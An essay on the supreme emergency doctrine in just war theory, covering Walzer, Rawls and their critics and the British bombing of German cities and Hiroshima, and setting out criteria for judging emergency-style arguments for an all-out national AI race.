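# Supreme emergency reasoning in arguments for an all-out AI race

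## What is a supreme emergency, and what is it supposed to permit?

A supreme emergency is an imminent threat of catastrophe to a political community. The supreme emergency doctrine holds that leaders facing such a threat may avert it by means that morality and law otherwise forbid. The standard example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940. No other great power was fighting on its side, Nazi Germany looked likely to win, and British bombers could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. Defenders of the doctrine say Britain was permitted to bomb German cities with the intention of killing their residents, but only while it remained in that position.

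The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from Winston Churchill. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1977) turned it into a doctrine with conditions, and most of the later debate is about those conditions.

Walzer was writing about war, but an argument of the same form now appears in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some people hold that it would be so terrible for a rival state to reach the most advanced AI first that their own country must put speed ahead of nearly everything else. An all-out AI race is a national effort to get there first that treats speed as overriding other limits. Few advocates of racing speak of supreme emergency, so the comparison usually comes from others. Making it fairly requires knowing what the original doctrine demands beyond a frightening enemy.

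### The rule that gives way

Just war theory is mainly divided into *jus ad bellum*, which covers when people may go to war, and *jus in bello*, which covers how they may fight. A country with a just cause, such as resisting an invasion, can still fight unjustly, and an aggressor's soldiers can follow the rules of conduct. The philosopher Brian Orend (2005), in *Is There a Supreme Emergency Exemption?*, writes that the rules of conduct are kept separate because they stop wars from escalating into indiscriminate slaughter, whichever side is in the right.

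The most important of those rules is noncombatant immunity, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Orend lists two others, a requirement that force against military targets be proportionate and a ban on means that are evil in themselves, such as poisonous weapons. The argument for immunity is that civilians, unlike soldiers, pose no threat, and this is as true of enemy civilians as of one's own.

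Noncombatant immunity allows some acts that kill civilians. Under the principle of double effect, a commander may bomb an arms factory knowing that some people nearby will probably die, provided that their deaths are neither the aim of the attack nor a means to that aim, and are not out of proportion to the military gain. The principle does not permit bombing a residential district to break the enemy's morale, because the deaths are the means of breaking it. As Orend points out, double effect is no help in a supreme emergency, since the supreme emergency doctrine is for cases in which leaders intend to kill innocent people.

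### Walzer's criteria

Walzer writes that "emergency" and "crisis" are "cant words" that prepare people for acts of brutality. Every war is an emergency, so calling a war one proves nothing. He requires a supreme emergency to meet two criteria, the imminence of the danger and its nature. In practice, the threat must be near enough that waiting would forfeit the chance to avert it, and it must be "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A monstrous threat twenty years away therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does an invasion next week by an enemy who only wants a border province.

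People at war seldom agree about how serious the danger is, so arguments about emergency tend to rest only on how close it is. Walzer's example is a 1932 remark by the British politician Stanley Baldwin that a man with his back to the wall, about to be killed, will use any weapon he has, whatever he promised. Walzer rejects this for two reasons. First, individuals do not always strike at the innocent to save themselves, and others often say it is their duty not to. Second, a state's defeat is not equivalent to a man's death. A government can say its back is to the wall whether defeat would mean a small loss of territory, embarrassment for its leaders, heavy indemnities, a political system remade by the victor, the end of national independence, or the exile or murder of millions.

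Ordinary defeat does not qualify as a supreme emergency. Most wars end with one side losing, so if defeat were enough, the rules of war would lapse for one side in most wars. Walzer uses Nazism as his standard for what does qualify, because its final victory would have been "immeasurably awful". The dangers he imagines for other cases are enslavement and extermination.

Walzer does not say exactly where on the list of defeats the exception begins, and loss of independence is the hard case. The usual reading treats even life as a puppet or satellite state as ordinary defeat, although Walzer calls the survival and freedom of political communities the highest values of international society, which might suggest that conquest is enough. His later essay *Emergency Ethics* supports the stricter, usual reading. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty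 Hands*, he rules out acting on "anything less than communal death".

Walzer writes that recognising a grave and imminent threat "neither compels nor permits attacks on the innocent" while other means of fighting and winning remain. This is the condition of necessity, which requires that no less wrongful means would avert the threat. Leaders can never be sure that they have met it. Walzer describes their choice as a wager of a "determinate crime" against an "immeasurable evil", and leaders who avert the evil may still have committed a crime that victory did not require. He says they must study the case, take the best advice they can find, look for alternatives, and check that their fear is neither hysterical nor self-serving. They must try any alternative that has a reasonable chance of working. He declines to put numbers on any of this, but he holds that the more certain a German victory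 looked without the bombing, the stronger the case for the bombing was.

Later writers tend to add being a victim of aggression to Walzer's two criteria, though his British example already takes it for granted. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* (Coleman 2015) requires that the state be the victim of aggression, that it be about to lose militarily, and that the consequences of losing be catastrophic. Orend's summary is much the same, except that he wants public proof both of the coming defeat and of the massacre or enslavement that would follow. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011), which defends the doctrine as a tightly limited one, likewise reads it as covering only nations that are fighting a just war. Stating this condition matters more when a rival is only building something than in wartime, when someone has already attacked.

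### Who may invoke it, and for what

John Rawls (1999) took the term from Walzer in *The Law of Peoples* and did not think he departed from Walzer significantly, but his grounds are different. He writes that Britain's early bombing was arguably justifiable because Nazism threatened "incalculable moral and political evil for civilized life everywhere", and because constitutional democracy and its place in European history were at stake. He does not offer Britain's own survival as a reason. He grants the exemption to all "well-ordered" societies, which include liberal democracies and "decent" non-liberal peoples, who are not aggressive and respect basic human rights.

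Walzer also considers whether, if the Nazis had threatened Britain alone, its leaders could have overridden the rights of innocent people to save it. He is inclined to say yes, "though not without hesitation and worry", because leaders may sacrifice themselves for the moral law but not their countrymen. Rawls never rejects this outright, but his grounds for the exception don't support it. His earlier essay *50 Years After Hiroshima* (1995), which calls the exception "extreme crisis", even allows that a democratic people might do better to accept defeat if the enemy offered moderate terms and a workable political relationship afterwards. Hitler offered no one such terms. So a nation facing ruin when no other country is threatened has a claim to the exception under Walzer's version and perhaps none under Rawls's. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron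 asks whether that nation's enemies could make the same claim.

Rawls also adds a condition about results, which Walzer leaves mostly implicit. Britain had to be sure that the bombing would do "some substantial good", and a "doubtful marginal gain" could not justify it. Rawls notes that a supreme emergency does not lift every prohibition. The ban on torturing prisoners of war, for example, remains.

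Orend accepts that supreme emergencies happen. His clearest cases are peoples facing genocide, such as the Armenians during the First World War and the Rwandan Tutsis in the 1990s. He expects the genuine victims to be small and weak communities, not great powers. He thinks the United States was not in a supreme emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and he finds it hard to imagine any state putting it in one, except through a war with Russia or China involving weapons of mass destruction.

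Orend denies that the emergency makes it permissible to kill civilians. He argues that a community on the edge of destruction will do whatever it can to survive, so it is useful to give it rules of prudence. Extreme measures must be a last resort. The state should declare publicly what it intends, which gives the aggressor a reason to pause, and should appeal to other countries for help. Its purpose must be survival, not revenge. Above all, the measures need a reasonable probability of success. Orend doubts that the usual example meets this condition, because if the enemy's army is the danger, it is not obvious how killing the enemy's civilians would stop it. A state that survives by such means owes its citizens and the world a full public account afterwards.

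### Dirty hands

"Permit" thus means something different for each of these writers. Walzer's sense comes from his earlier idea of dirty hands. In *Political Action* (1973), he wrote that an act of government may be "exactly the right thing to do in utilitarian terms", meaning that it has the best overall results, and still leave whoever does it guilty of a wrong. Nick and de Wijze (2023) read the essay as a rejection of two simpler positions. Absolutists rule out the wrongful act whatever its consequences, while the cost-benefit view holds that an act with the best consequences is not wrong.

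Walzer's examples in 1973 were fairly modest. One was a good politician who bribes a ward boss for votes, and another was a leader who has a suspected terrorist tortured in the hope of saving hundreds of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work narrows the excuse for dirty hands to something like supreme emergency.

Applied to the bombing, this means leaders in a real supreme emergency have a duty to give the order and are guilty of a crime when they give it. They override the victims' rights, but the victims still have those rights. Several philosophers think this view is contradictory. Rawls instead describes an exemption that temporarily sets aside civilians' protected status, and he says little about guilt. Orend argues that the act remains wrong and the emergency provides only an excuse, like the one people grant someone who did a dreadful thing in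 terror for their life. The difference has some practical importance, because an excuse suits a person who acts at the last minute under unbearable pressure much better than it suits a policy that a government plans and funds years in advance.

### Self-defence, military necessity and cost-benefit reasoning

A person under attack may fight back against the attacker. Orend imagines a victim who instead grabs a passer-by to use as a shield. Others may forgive the panic, but the passer-by had done nothing to lose her rights. Supreme emergency is a claim that a community may violate innocent people's rights to save itself, even though this victim may not. Walzer admits that he has trouble explaining why. He says the reason cannot just be the number of lives at stake, since large nations would then have entitlements that small ones lack. His best explanation is that human life can go on despite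 the occasional murder, whereas the enslavement or massacre of whole peoples would make the world "literally unbearable".

Military necessity is the common claim that some measure will help to win a war. Orend observes that the drafters of the laws of war already allowed for it, so nobody can use it as a reason for breaking them. Chris Brown notes in *Michael Walzer (1935–present)* that lawyers do not recognise supreme emergency as a basis for suspending the rules either. Supreme emergency is a moral doctrine, distinct from the plea of necessity that states can make in international law.

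Cost-benefit reasoning is harder to exclude, because a wager between two evils looks much like a calculation, but a threshold separates the two. If only totals mattered, it would be right to kill 278,966 civilians (Walzer made the number up) whenever that spared a larger number of other people, even by shortening a war that was already going well. Walzer finds the idea horrendous. Rawls insisted in 1995 that the exemption involves no balancing of interests, only a judgement about whether certain objective circumstances are present, and complained that means-end reasoning "justifies too much, too easily". Below the threshold, then, saving lives or time cannot justify killing civilians. Orend suspects that Walzer leans towards judging acts by their results once the threshold is passed, and it is hard to see what else could guide the choice there.

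### From war to AI

The AI debate uses four more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such tasks. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state overpower or coerce all others, including nuclear powers. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, and it can happen to whichever country builds the system.

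Anyone who claims a supreme emergency, over AI as much as in a war, has five things to show.

1. Gravity. The threat is a catastrophe for a political community, on the scale of massacre, enslavement or the community's extinction, and not an ordinary defeat. This is Walzer's criterion. Rawls's grounds point to something wider, a threat to civilised life in general.
2. Imminence. The threat is so close that waiting would forfeit the chance to avert it. This is Walzer's too.
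3. Necessity. No less wrongful means would avert the threat. Walzer requires this in addition to his two criteria, and Orend's last resort, public declaration and appeal for help are ways of checking it.
4. Prospect of success. The forbidden act stands a reasonable chance of averting the threat. Rawls and Orend state this outright, whereas Walzer mostly assumes it.
5. End point. Some stated fact or date ends the emergency and restores the suspended limits. None of the three lists this as a condition. It is an inference from the way they judge the British case: Walzer dates the emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942 and condemns the bombing of cities that went on afterwards, a verdict that makes sense only if outsiders can tell when an emergency is over.

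## How did the doctrine come out of the Second World War?

Churchill first wrote of a "supreme emergency" in a memorandum about shipping on 16 December 1939, when he was First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy. He wanted to lay mines in Norwegian territorial waters, and he asked the Cabinet to override Norway's legal rights as a neutral state. He did not propose attacking civilians. His memoir *The Gathering Storm*, reissued as an e-book by Distributed Proofreaders Canada (2019), includes the full memorandum.

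### Norwegian iron ore

German industry depended on iron ore from northern Sweden. In summer the ore was shipped from the Baltic port of Lulea. Ice closed Lulea from mid-December to mid-April, so much of the ore went by rail to Narvik in Norway. German ships collected it there and sailed home inside Norwegian waters, out of the Royal Navy's reach. Mines in those waters would force the ships into the open sea, where the navy could intercept them.

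Butler (1957), in *Grand Strategy*, a volume of the British official history, reports the Ministry of Economic Warfare's estimate of what losing Narvik might do to Germany. Germany needed about 750,000 tons of Swedish ore a month. Without Narvik it could get at most 500,000 tons a month in winter, so it would be a million tons short by the end of April. The ministry expected this to cause "acute industrial embarrassment". After that the ice would melt and Germany might make up the loss through Lulea, unless Britain found a way to close that port too.

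Churchill conceded that the mining would break international law, but called the breach technical. He argued that Britain could suspend some of the law's conventions for a while because it was fighting for the rule of law and for small countries. He wrote that "small nations must not tie our hands" and that the letter of the law must not "in supreme emergency" obstruct those charged with protecting it.

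Churchill's own papers show little sign of the emergency. In the memorandum he recommends the mining as an offensive operation with a good chance of shortening the war, and he mentions defeat only when describing in general terms what was at stake. Nine days later he wrote to the head of the navy that Britain's position compared "very favourably" with that of 1914. Others doubted that the plan would do much. Australia's High Commissioner in London, Bruce (1940), in *Cablegram 27*, told his prime minister in January that losing the Narvik ore was "probably not really serious to Germany". Hitler did say in February that without Swedish ore Germany would soon be fighting with wooden sticks, but he was talking about the whole Swedish supply, not just the ore shipped through Narvik.

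The Cabinet hesitated for months. The navy finally laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day.

Walzer finds two arguments in the memorandum and rejects both. The first is that the juster side in a war has more rights. He replies that even if Britain had gained rights against Germany, the Norwegians who would die had done nothing to lose theirs. Churchill spoke of suspending conventions only "for a space", but the deaths would be permanent. The second argument is the emergency itself. Walzer accepts that defeating Nazism was morally necessary, but the Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and Britain was looking for a quick victory. He calls the mining "only a piece of expediency" because Britain was breaking the rule early in the war rather than as a last resort.

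Churchill had also counted on a German counter-attack, writing that Britain had "more to gain than lose" from one. Germany had prepared its invasion before the mines were laid, so they did not cause it. Walzer thinks the invasion was a response to the months of British planning, which Hitler's agents had followed, and he notes that Hitler had originally preferred a neutral Norway. Germany kept its ore supply and occupied Norway for the rest of the war.

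### How British bombers came to attack cities

By the autumn of 1940 the danger was much greater. France had fallen, and the British army had no foothold in western Europe. According to Butler, the Chiefs of Staff thought in September that Britain could not successfully attack Germany on land in 1941. They proposed to wear Germany down by blockade and bombing until a general offensive became possible in the spring of 1942. Churchill, now prime minister, wrote that "the Bombers alone provide the means of victory".

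At first, British bombers had orders to spare civilians. A directive of June 1940 required crews to identify and aim at particular targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In late August, German aircraft bombed London, apparently by mistake, and British bombers retaliated against Berlin the next night. Heavy German raids on London followed. On 30 October, the Cabinet decided to keep to military targets but to make the people living around them "feel the weight of the war". Butler treats this as an important step towards area bombing, which in practice extended the air war to civilians. On 16 December, after the Germans had devastated Coventry, Birmingham and Bristol, 134 British bombers attacked the industrial city of Mannheim with no specific target.

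In January 1941 the government made Germany's synthetic oil plants the air force's sole primary target. But because of bad weather and competing demands, the bombers attacked oil targets alone on just three nights between 1 January and 27 February, compared with nineteen nights on naval targets.

The bombers were also missing most of what they aimed at. Bomber losses in daylight were too high, so crews flew at night with poor navigational equipment. Until cameras came into use, the air force largely had to rely on the crews' reports of where the bombs fell. In August 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compared 633 photographs from raids in June and July with the crews' claims. His findings, known as the Butt report, showed that one in three aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was one in four over Germany as a whole and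 one in ten over the Ruhr, the main industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. Walzer adds that about a third of the bombers sent out never attacked their target, so only two or three in every ten of those sent out came within five miles. A post-war study found that 49 per cent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had landed in open country.

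The air staff disputed Butt's statistics and produced a plan to destroy 43 German towns with 4,000 bombers. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, said such a fleet could win the war in six months. Churchill was sceptical, and the air staff then claimed only that bombing would weaken Germany enough for the army to return to the Continent.

The area bombing directive followed on 14 February 1942. It ordered crews to aim at built-up areas and "not, for instance, the dockyards or aircraft factories". Its stated purpose was to destroy civilian morale. Eight days later Arthur Harris took over Bomber Command. At the end of March Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, supported the policy with an estimate that bombing working-class districts would make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. Patrick Blackett, the navy's chief scientist, thought Cherwell had overestimated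 what the bombers could do by 600 per cent.

The government never admitted any of this to the public. Walzer cites opinion surveys which found that even in 1944 the overwhelming majority of Britons believed the raids were aimed solely at military targets. In a 1941 poll, 45 per cent of respondents in heavily bombed central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in some rural areas of northern England that had barely been bombed.

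### The deaths, and when they came

Navigation improved quickly after 1942, and specific military targets had top priority before the invasion of France in June 1944. Attacks on cities still kept growing. On one night in October 1944, Duisburg received 4,547 tons of bombs, compared with the 1,600 tons that Butler gives as a typical load.

Between 13 and 15 February 1945, with the war almost won, Allied bombers destroyed much of Dresden. Claims about the death toll have ranged from about 20,000 to 500,000, and a few go up to a million. In 1977 Walzer put it at about 100,000. A commission of historians appointed by the city has since largely settled the question. The City of Dresden's *Dresden historical commission publishes final report* (2015) describes two independent counts, one from records of recovered and buried bodies and the other from the city's register offices. The commission concluded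 that the raids killed up to 25,000 people, which agrees with official figures from 1945 and 1946. It also tested the common beliefs that huge numbers of refugees died uncounted or that the fire left no remains, and found that neither could account for many more deaths.

Walzer says the whole campaign killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. He says Allied terror bombing killed more than half a million civilians in Germany and Japan together. These are round figures from the 1970s, and the Dresden correction is a reason to treat them with caution.

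Walzer's moral verdict on the bombing depends more on when it happened than on its scale. In 1940 and 1941 German armies were winning everywhere and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon against Germany, so he concludes that the threat met both his criteria. His main evidence that the emergency ended comes from Churchill, who wrote in July 1942 that Britain had planned to win by bombing "in the days when we were fighting alone". Since then the Soviet army had inflicted enormous losses on Germany and the United States had joined the war. Britain now had other ways to win, so necessity no longer justified the bombing.

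Churchill wanted the bombing to continue anyway, on an ever-increasing scale. From then on, in Walzer's account, its defenders argued about how long victory would take and how many lives would be lost. Harris said the raids would end the war sooner and save lives overall. The same might be true of many atrocities, and the threshold is meant to exclude this kind of reasoning. Most of the Germans who died in the city raids died in this later period, when by Walzer's standard no emergency excused the bombing. Churchill did not suggest reviewing the policy of bombing cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts" until after Dresden.

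The date when the emergency ended is open to argument. Britain stopped fighting alone in June 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. On a strict reading, the emergency ended then, eight months before the area bombing directive. But few people in early 1942 could be confident that the Soviet Union would survive, and Rawls allows that the emergency might have lasted until the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943. Even on that later date, the emergency was over long before the bombing of Dresden.

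### Could the bombing have averted defeat?

Walzer asks readers to suppose that without bombing cities, the chance of eventually defeating Germany would have been radically reduced, and he calls this exercise a "morally important fantasy". He doesn't assert that the bombing was Britain's only hope. His verdict on 1940 is therefore conditional, and the historical evidence for the condition is weak.

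Britain could have lost in 1940 or 1941 by invasion or by starvation. Fighter aircraft and the navy were the main defence against invasion. Churchill's sentence about bombers as the means of victory begins "The Fighters are our salvation". Bombers helped in the summer of 1940 by attacking the vessels Germany was assembling in the Channel ports, but those were military targets. On 30 October, after the Battle of Britain had petered out, the Cabinet decided to make German civilians feel the war. Many in government still feared an invasion in the spring, but nobody had a clear explanation of how burning Mannheim would prevent one.

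Starvation was the more persistent danger, because submarines, ships and aircraft were sinking the merchant vessels that fed the country. The bombing offensive competed for aircraft with the defence of shipping. When the Admiralty asked for more aircraft, the air staff objected that in principle all effort should go into hitting Germany, with "only the bare minimum" for protective duties, in Butler's paraphrase. The two services reached a compromise, and in March 1941 the government turned most of Bomber Command's effort to the battle in the Atlantic. Bombers also laid mines in enemy waters, and these mines had sunk an estimated 75 ships by the end of February 1941.

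Butler, who had access to British and captured German records, judges that the early attempts to paralyse German industry were "quite ineffective", and that dropping more bombs would not have changed this at the time. The Butt report is often taken as evidence that Britain had to bomb cities, since it could hit nothing else. The report also counts against the prospect of success, because a force that put half its bombs in open country was not much use against cities either.

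In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, the international relations scholar Alex Bellamy goes further and denies that events forced the choice on Britain. Senior air officers had favoured attacking enemy morale since 1918. Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, said that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy army while "ours is to defeat the enemy nation". In Bellamy's view, the air force had spent twenty years preparing to do little except bomb cities, which left ministers in 1940 to choose between that and doing nothing. He prefers the ideas of John Slessor, an officer who argued in the 1930s for attacking supply lines, communications and headquarters in support of an army.

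Bellamy's account is convincing about where the policy came from but less convincing about the alternative, because Slessor's method needed an army in the field, and Britain had none in western Europe after June 1940. Bellamy also points out that German production in July 1944 was more than three times that of February 1942. That weakens Harris's claims, but it can't show what production would have been without the raids, and it mostly concerns years when the emergency was already over.

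Walzer's remaining argument concerns the longer term. Britain might survive and still have no means of beating a Germany that controlled the Continent, and in 1940 its leaders honestly believed that bombing was the only way to change that. They had some excuse for believing this before the Butt report came out in August 1941, and much less afterwards. Even so, a plan to wear an enemy down by 1942 differs from a last-minute act to prevent a catastrophe. The danger in 1940 was real enough to count as a supreme emergency, but the evidence that bombing civilians was a way out of it is poor.

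### Hiroshima

The American decision to use the atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 had a simpler defence, that the bomb would save more lives than it took. American planners expected an invasion of Japan to last well into 1946 and cause up to a million more American casualties, with much higher Japanese losses. The battle for Okinawa alone had caused almost 80,000 American casualties and killed nearly all of the 120,000 Japanese defenders. Fire-bombing would meanwhile continue, and one raid on Tokyo in March had already killed an estimated 100,000 people.

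Walzer replies that this argument differs in form from the British one. The claim in 1940 was that the Nazis would win and slaughter their opponents if Britain did not bomb cities. In 1945 it was that if the United States did not drop the atomic bomb, it would carry out a worse slaughter that its own leaders were threatening. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, made this argument when he defended the two bombs as less deadly than continued incendiary raids.

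The United States faced that choice because it insisted on unconditional surrender. Walzer thinks it should never have demanded this of Japan, whose rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than the Nazis. In his view, justice required defeating Japan but not conquering it, so if conquest meant killing people on that scale, the United States had to accept less than unconditional surrender.

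He perhaps gives too little weight to China, where Japanese forces were still fighting. American restraint would not have stopped all the killing, and a Chinese government might have described the situation differently. People who suffered under Japanese occupation may also find the word "ordinary" strange. But the American claim still fails, because by the summer of 1945 Japan could not destroy or enslave the United States.

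Rawls reached the same verdict in his 1995 essay on Hiroshima. He held that the United States never faced an extreme crisis in its war with Japan, so the exemption covered neither the atomic bombs nor the fire raids before them. He also blamed a failure of statesmanship, arguing that American leaders owed the Japanese people a serious attempt at negotiation before such attacks and did not make one.

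## Should any emergency override the ban on killing civilians?

Much of the philosophical writing on Walzer's doctrine is critical, but the critics disagree. Some hold that no danger could justify deliberately killing civilians. Others accept that some danger might, but object that Walzer sets the threshold too low or that nobody should trust a government with that permission.

### Killing the innocent as a means

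The best-known modern absolutist is the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In 1956 she opposed Oxford University's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the president who ordered the atomic bombings. Her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* argues that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. She did not deny that the bombs had probably saved many lives, but argued that the Allies had created the choice themselves by insisting on unconditional surrender. Walzer later made the same point.

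An absolute ban on killing civilians is easy to defend in the case of Japan in 1945, because the United States could have offered terms, but much harder to defend when a people is about to be destroyed. Igor Primoratz's entry on terrorism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two attempts to defend the ban even then. Alan Gewirth held that all innocent people have an absolute right not to be "the intended victims of a homicidal project". Per Bauhn added that people are responsible for what they do directly but, outside certain special circumstances, not for what they fail to stop others from deliberately doing. On this view, if Britain had refused to bomb cities and the Nazis had gone on to murder millions more, only the Nazis would have been responsible for those murders.

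Leaders, unlike bystanders, have a duty to protect their population, but that duty does not by itself require them to do so by any means whatever. Protecting the population is a government's first job, which looks like one of Bauhn's special circumstances. Bellamy, although he rejects the exception, cites Augustine's view that failing to protect the innocent when one can is as much a crime as the injustice itself. He thinks people rightly condemned the Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica in 1995 for failing to protect the town's civilians. But nobody condemned the peacekeepers for failing to massacre Serb civilians.

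The size of the possible loss is a better argument against absolutism. Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, quotes Hegel's warning that doing justice should not mean letting the world perish. An absolutist must keep to the rule even if one deliberate killing would save an entire people. Some philosophers who find this incredible, but who also deny that only results matter, adopt threshold deontology, the view that certain acts are wrong regardless of their results unless refraining would be catastrophic. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, points to Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre*, which contrasts this view with both absolutism and utilitarianism. Walzer's doctrine is a threshold view, and its weakness, as usual with such views, is that nobody has a principled way of saying where the threshold lies.

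Orend excuses leaders who break the rule only if they act from something like animal terror. Primoratz doubts that governments ever decide this way, because they discuss killing enemy civilians in committees, with time to compare alternatives. He sees no sign of mortal terror in the well-documented British decision. He adds that a leader who did behave like a terrified animal "would be excused from the deliberations".

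### Does the exception contradict the rest of the theory?

Colaner argues in *How Just War Theory May Survive Without the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that just war theory appears to contradict itself, because it forbids leaders from ever targeting civilians but also sometimes permits it. He worries less about confusing leaders than about the theory's credibility. Its main rival is the doctrine that war is hell, associated with the American Civil War general William Sherman. Sherman blamed everything that happens in a war on whoever started it, so soldiers resisting aggression could do no wrong. People drawn to this doctrine tend to think that war is a struggle for survival and that such struggles have no rules. If Walzer concedes that the rules give way when survival is at stake, they can say that he agrees with them.

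Walzer knows that his position is paradoxical but keeps it, because he thinks a more coherent theory would miss "the reality of war". In his view, a country can live with the paradox by doing what is necessary and then refusing to honour the people who did it. Britain did something like this. Harris received no peerage, unlike other well-known commanders, and when Walzer was writing, the bomber pilots had no plaque, despite their very heavy casualties. Walzer approves but thinks Churchill should have shared the disgrace.

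Colaner instead wants to remove the paradox by proposing a single absolute rule, that a country fighting a just war must use the least force that will achieve victory. The ban on targeting civilians then becomes a conditional rule with an exception for supreme emergencies. He accepts that this changes no practical recommendations and hopes only that more people will take the theory seriously.

A more serious problem with Colaner's proposal is that its only absolute rule, to win with the least force, seems to favour the atomic bombing of Japan, which he treats as a misuse of the emergency exception. By his figures, an invasion was expected to kill two million or more soldiers on both sides, while the bombs killed perhaps 200,000 civilians. To rule out the bombing, he needs the emergency threshold as a separate limit, which his single rule can't supply.

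Primoratz argues more simply that moral requirements often conflict, and that when one is weightier, people ought to follow it. The other requirement still counts, which is why regret is appropriate afterwards. On this account, a rule can give way in extreme cases without contradiction, and there is no need to talk about dirty hands or a duty to do wrong. But the ban on killing civilians is then no longer absolute. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands, Coady suggests that people who talk about dirty hands often reject absolute prohibitions while keeping "a certain wistful attachment to their flavour".

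Bellamy's related complaint is harder to answer. Walzer says that people lose their right not to be attacked only through their own actions, but in a supreme emergency, civilians lose their protection because of what their government has done to somebody else. Bellamy concludes that the doctrine is utilitarian and that it turns a right into a privilege, which the enemy's armed forces grant for as long as they can bear the consequences. Primoratz replies to the charge of utilitarianism that a utilitarian thinks *only* results count, whereas Walzer lets them count in extreme cases. That seems correct. But Bellamy is right that the protection has become conditional, and Walzer has to accept this implication of his view.

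### Terrorism, and who may use the exception

Walzer condemns all terrorism, which he defines as the random killing of civilians for a political goal. Nathanson (2010), in *The supreme emergency exception*, points out that the British raids on German cities before 1942 fit this definition because they deliberately attacked a limited number of people to influence a larger population and its leaders. Someone who defends those raids can't also hold that terrorism is always wrong. *Terrorism and the Ethics of War*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book in which Nathanson makes this argument, presents it as the claim that writers who allow exceptions to civilian immunity are not credible when they condemn other people's terrorism.

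Walzer calls the raids terror bombing and a crime, so he could answer that he never disguised what they were. But he thinks British leaders were right to commit this crime, while in his original account no insurgent could ever be right to commit it. The Australian philosopher Tony Coady centred his criticism on this difference. *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency* (Coady, 2004) argues that terrorism deserves outright condemnation, with no exemption for states, revolutionaries or anyone else.

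Walzer argues that insurgent terrorism is never justified, because it is unnecessary in a democracy, where people can pursue their grievances peacefully, and bound to fail against a totalitarian government, which is immune to it. But Nazi Germany was totalitarian, and Walzer thinks that bombing its civilians was justified. Coady therefore asks why only states should be allowed to use the supreme emergency exception. Some insurgents can reasonably claim to act for a political community. If they may use the exception, Coady sees no clear reason to refuse it to a huge corporation on which many livelihoods depend, or to a desperate individual. He thinks the exception is persuasive only while it is extremely rare, so he would rather abolish it than extend it.

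*Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* (Bertram, 2005) applies the argument to the cleric Yusuf al-Qaradawi's defence of Palestinian suicide bombings. Al-Qaradawi claimed that Palestinians had no other means of confronting their enemies. Bertram thinks this was false, but he points out that Walzer's defence of the British rests on the same kind of claim. Anyone who accepts the exception therefore has to answer al-Qaradawi on the facts and can't dismiss his plea as evil in itself. Bertram also finds Walzer much more forgiving of states that act under uncertainty than of other groups. Like Coady, Bertram would refuse the exception to everyone.

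When Walzer later reprinted an essay on terrorism, he added a remark conceding that a group without a state might be justified in using terrorism against a threat of genocide, though he thought no recent terrorists had faced such a threat. Primoratz goes further, saying that a stateless people has in principle the same claim as a state. He would still exclude corporations and individuals, because a people has a kind of value that corporations and individuals lack.

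### The value of a political community

Walzer tries to explain that value in *Emergency Ethics*. His explanation also addresses why a community may do what a person in mortal danger may not, a question *Just and Unjust Wars* left partly open. He borrows Edmund Burke's description of a political community as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. People inherit a way of life and expect to pass it on. A country can lose territory, prestige or its form of government and still keep this continuity, which Walzer calls "ongoingness". If it loses this continuity, it loses more than the sum of its members' lives, because a way of life ends too. He calls this a loss "greater than any we can imagine, except for the destruction of humanity itself".

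Critics often say that Walzer's view puts communities above individuals. Reiner (2015), in *‘Supreme Emergencies’, Ontological Holism, and Rights to Communal Membership*, replies that Walzer values the community only because it matters so much to its members. It shapes who they are and gives them a moral world, so they have the strongest possible interest in belonging to a community that governs itself.

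The reply makes Walzer's view more humane and explains why British leaders had an overwhelming reason to save Britain, but not why a child in Mannheim should have died for it. British ways of life were not part of that child's moral world. Walzer needs a further argument to show that the importance of what a community stands to lose can permit it to kill outsiders, and *Emergency Ethics* mostly appeals to the size of the loss.

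Lund grants that the doctrine is morally troubling but rejects the charge that it conflicts with Walzer's criticisms of utilitarianism, realism and terrorism by non-state groups. In his view, the exception is "tightly cabined" and fits Walzer's pluralism about the foundations of ethics, the weight he gives to political community, and his doubt that abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions. This is a fair answer to critics who think Walzer contradicts himself, but it doesn't address the objection that he is consistent and wrong. The exception is also tighter in some of Walzer's descriptions than in others.

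### A higher threshold

Primoratz finds four descriptions of a supreme emergency in Walzer's writings. The threat may be to morality itself, to many peoples whom an enemy would exterminate or enslave, to one people facing that fate, or merely to the "survival and freedom" of a political community.

He rejects the first because he can't make sense of a human life without morality. Even in the Nazi and Soviet camps, prisoners and guards went on thinking and acting morally. He rejects the last because it could mean only that a state loses its independence. Some states don't deserve to survive, and even when a legitimate one falls, its citizens don't lose everything decent in their lives.

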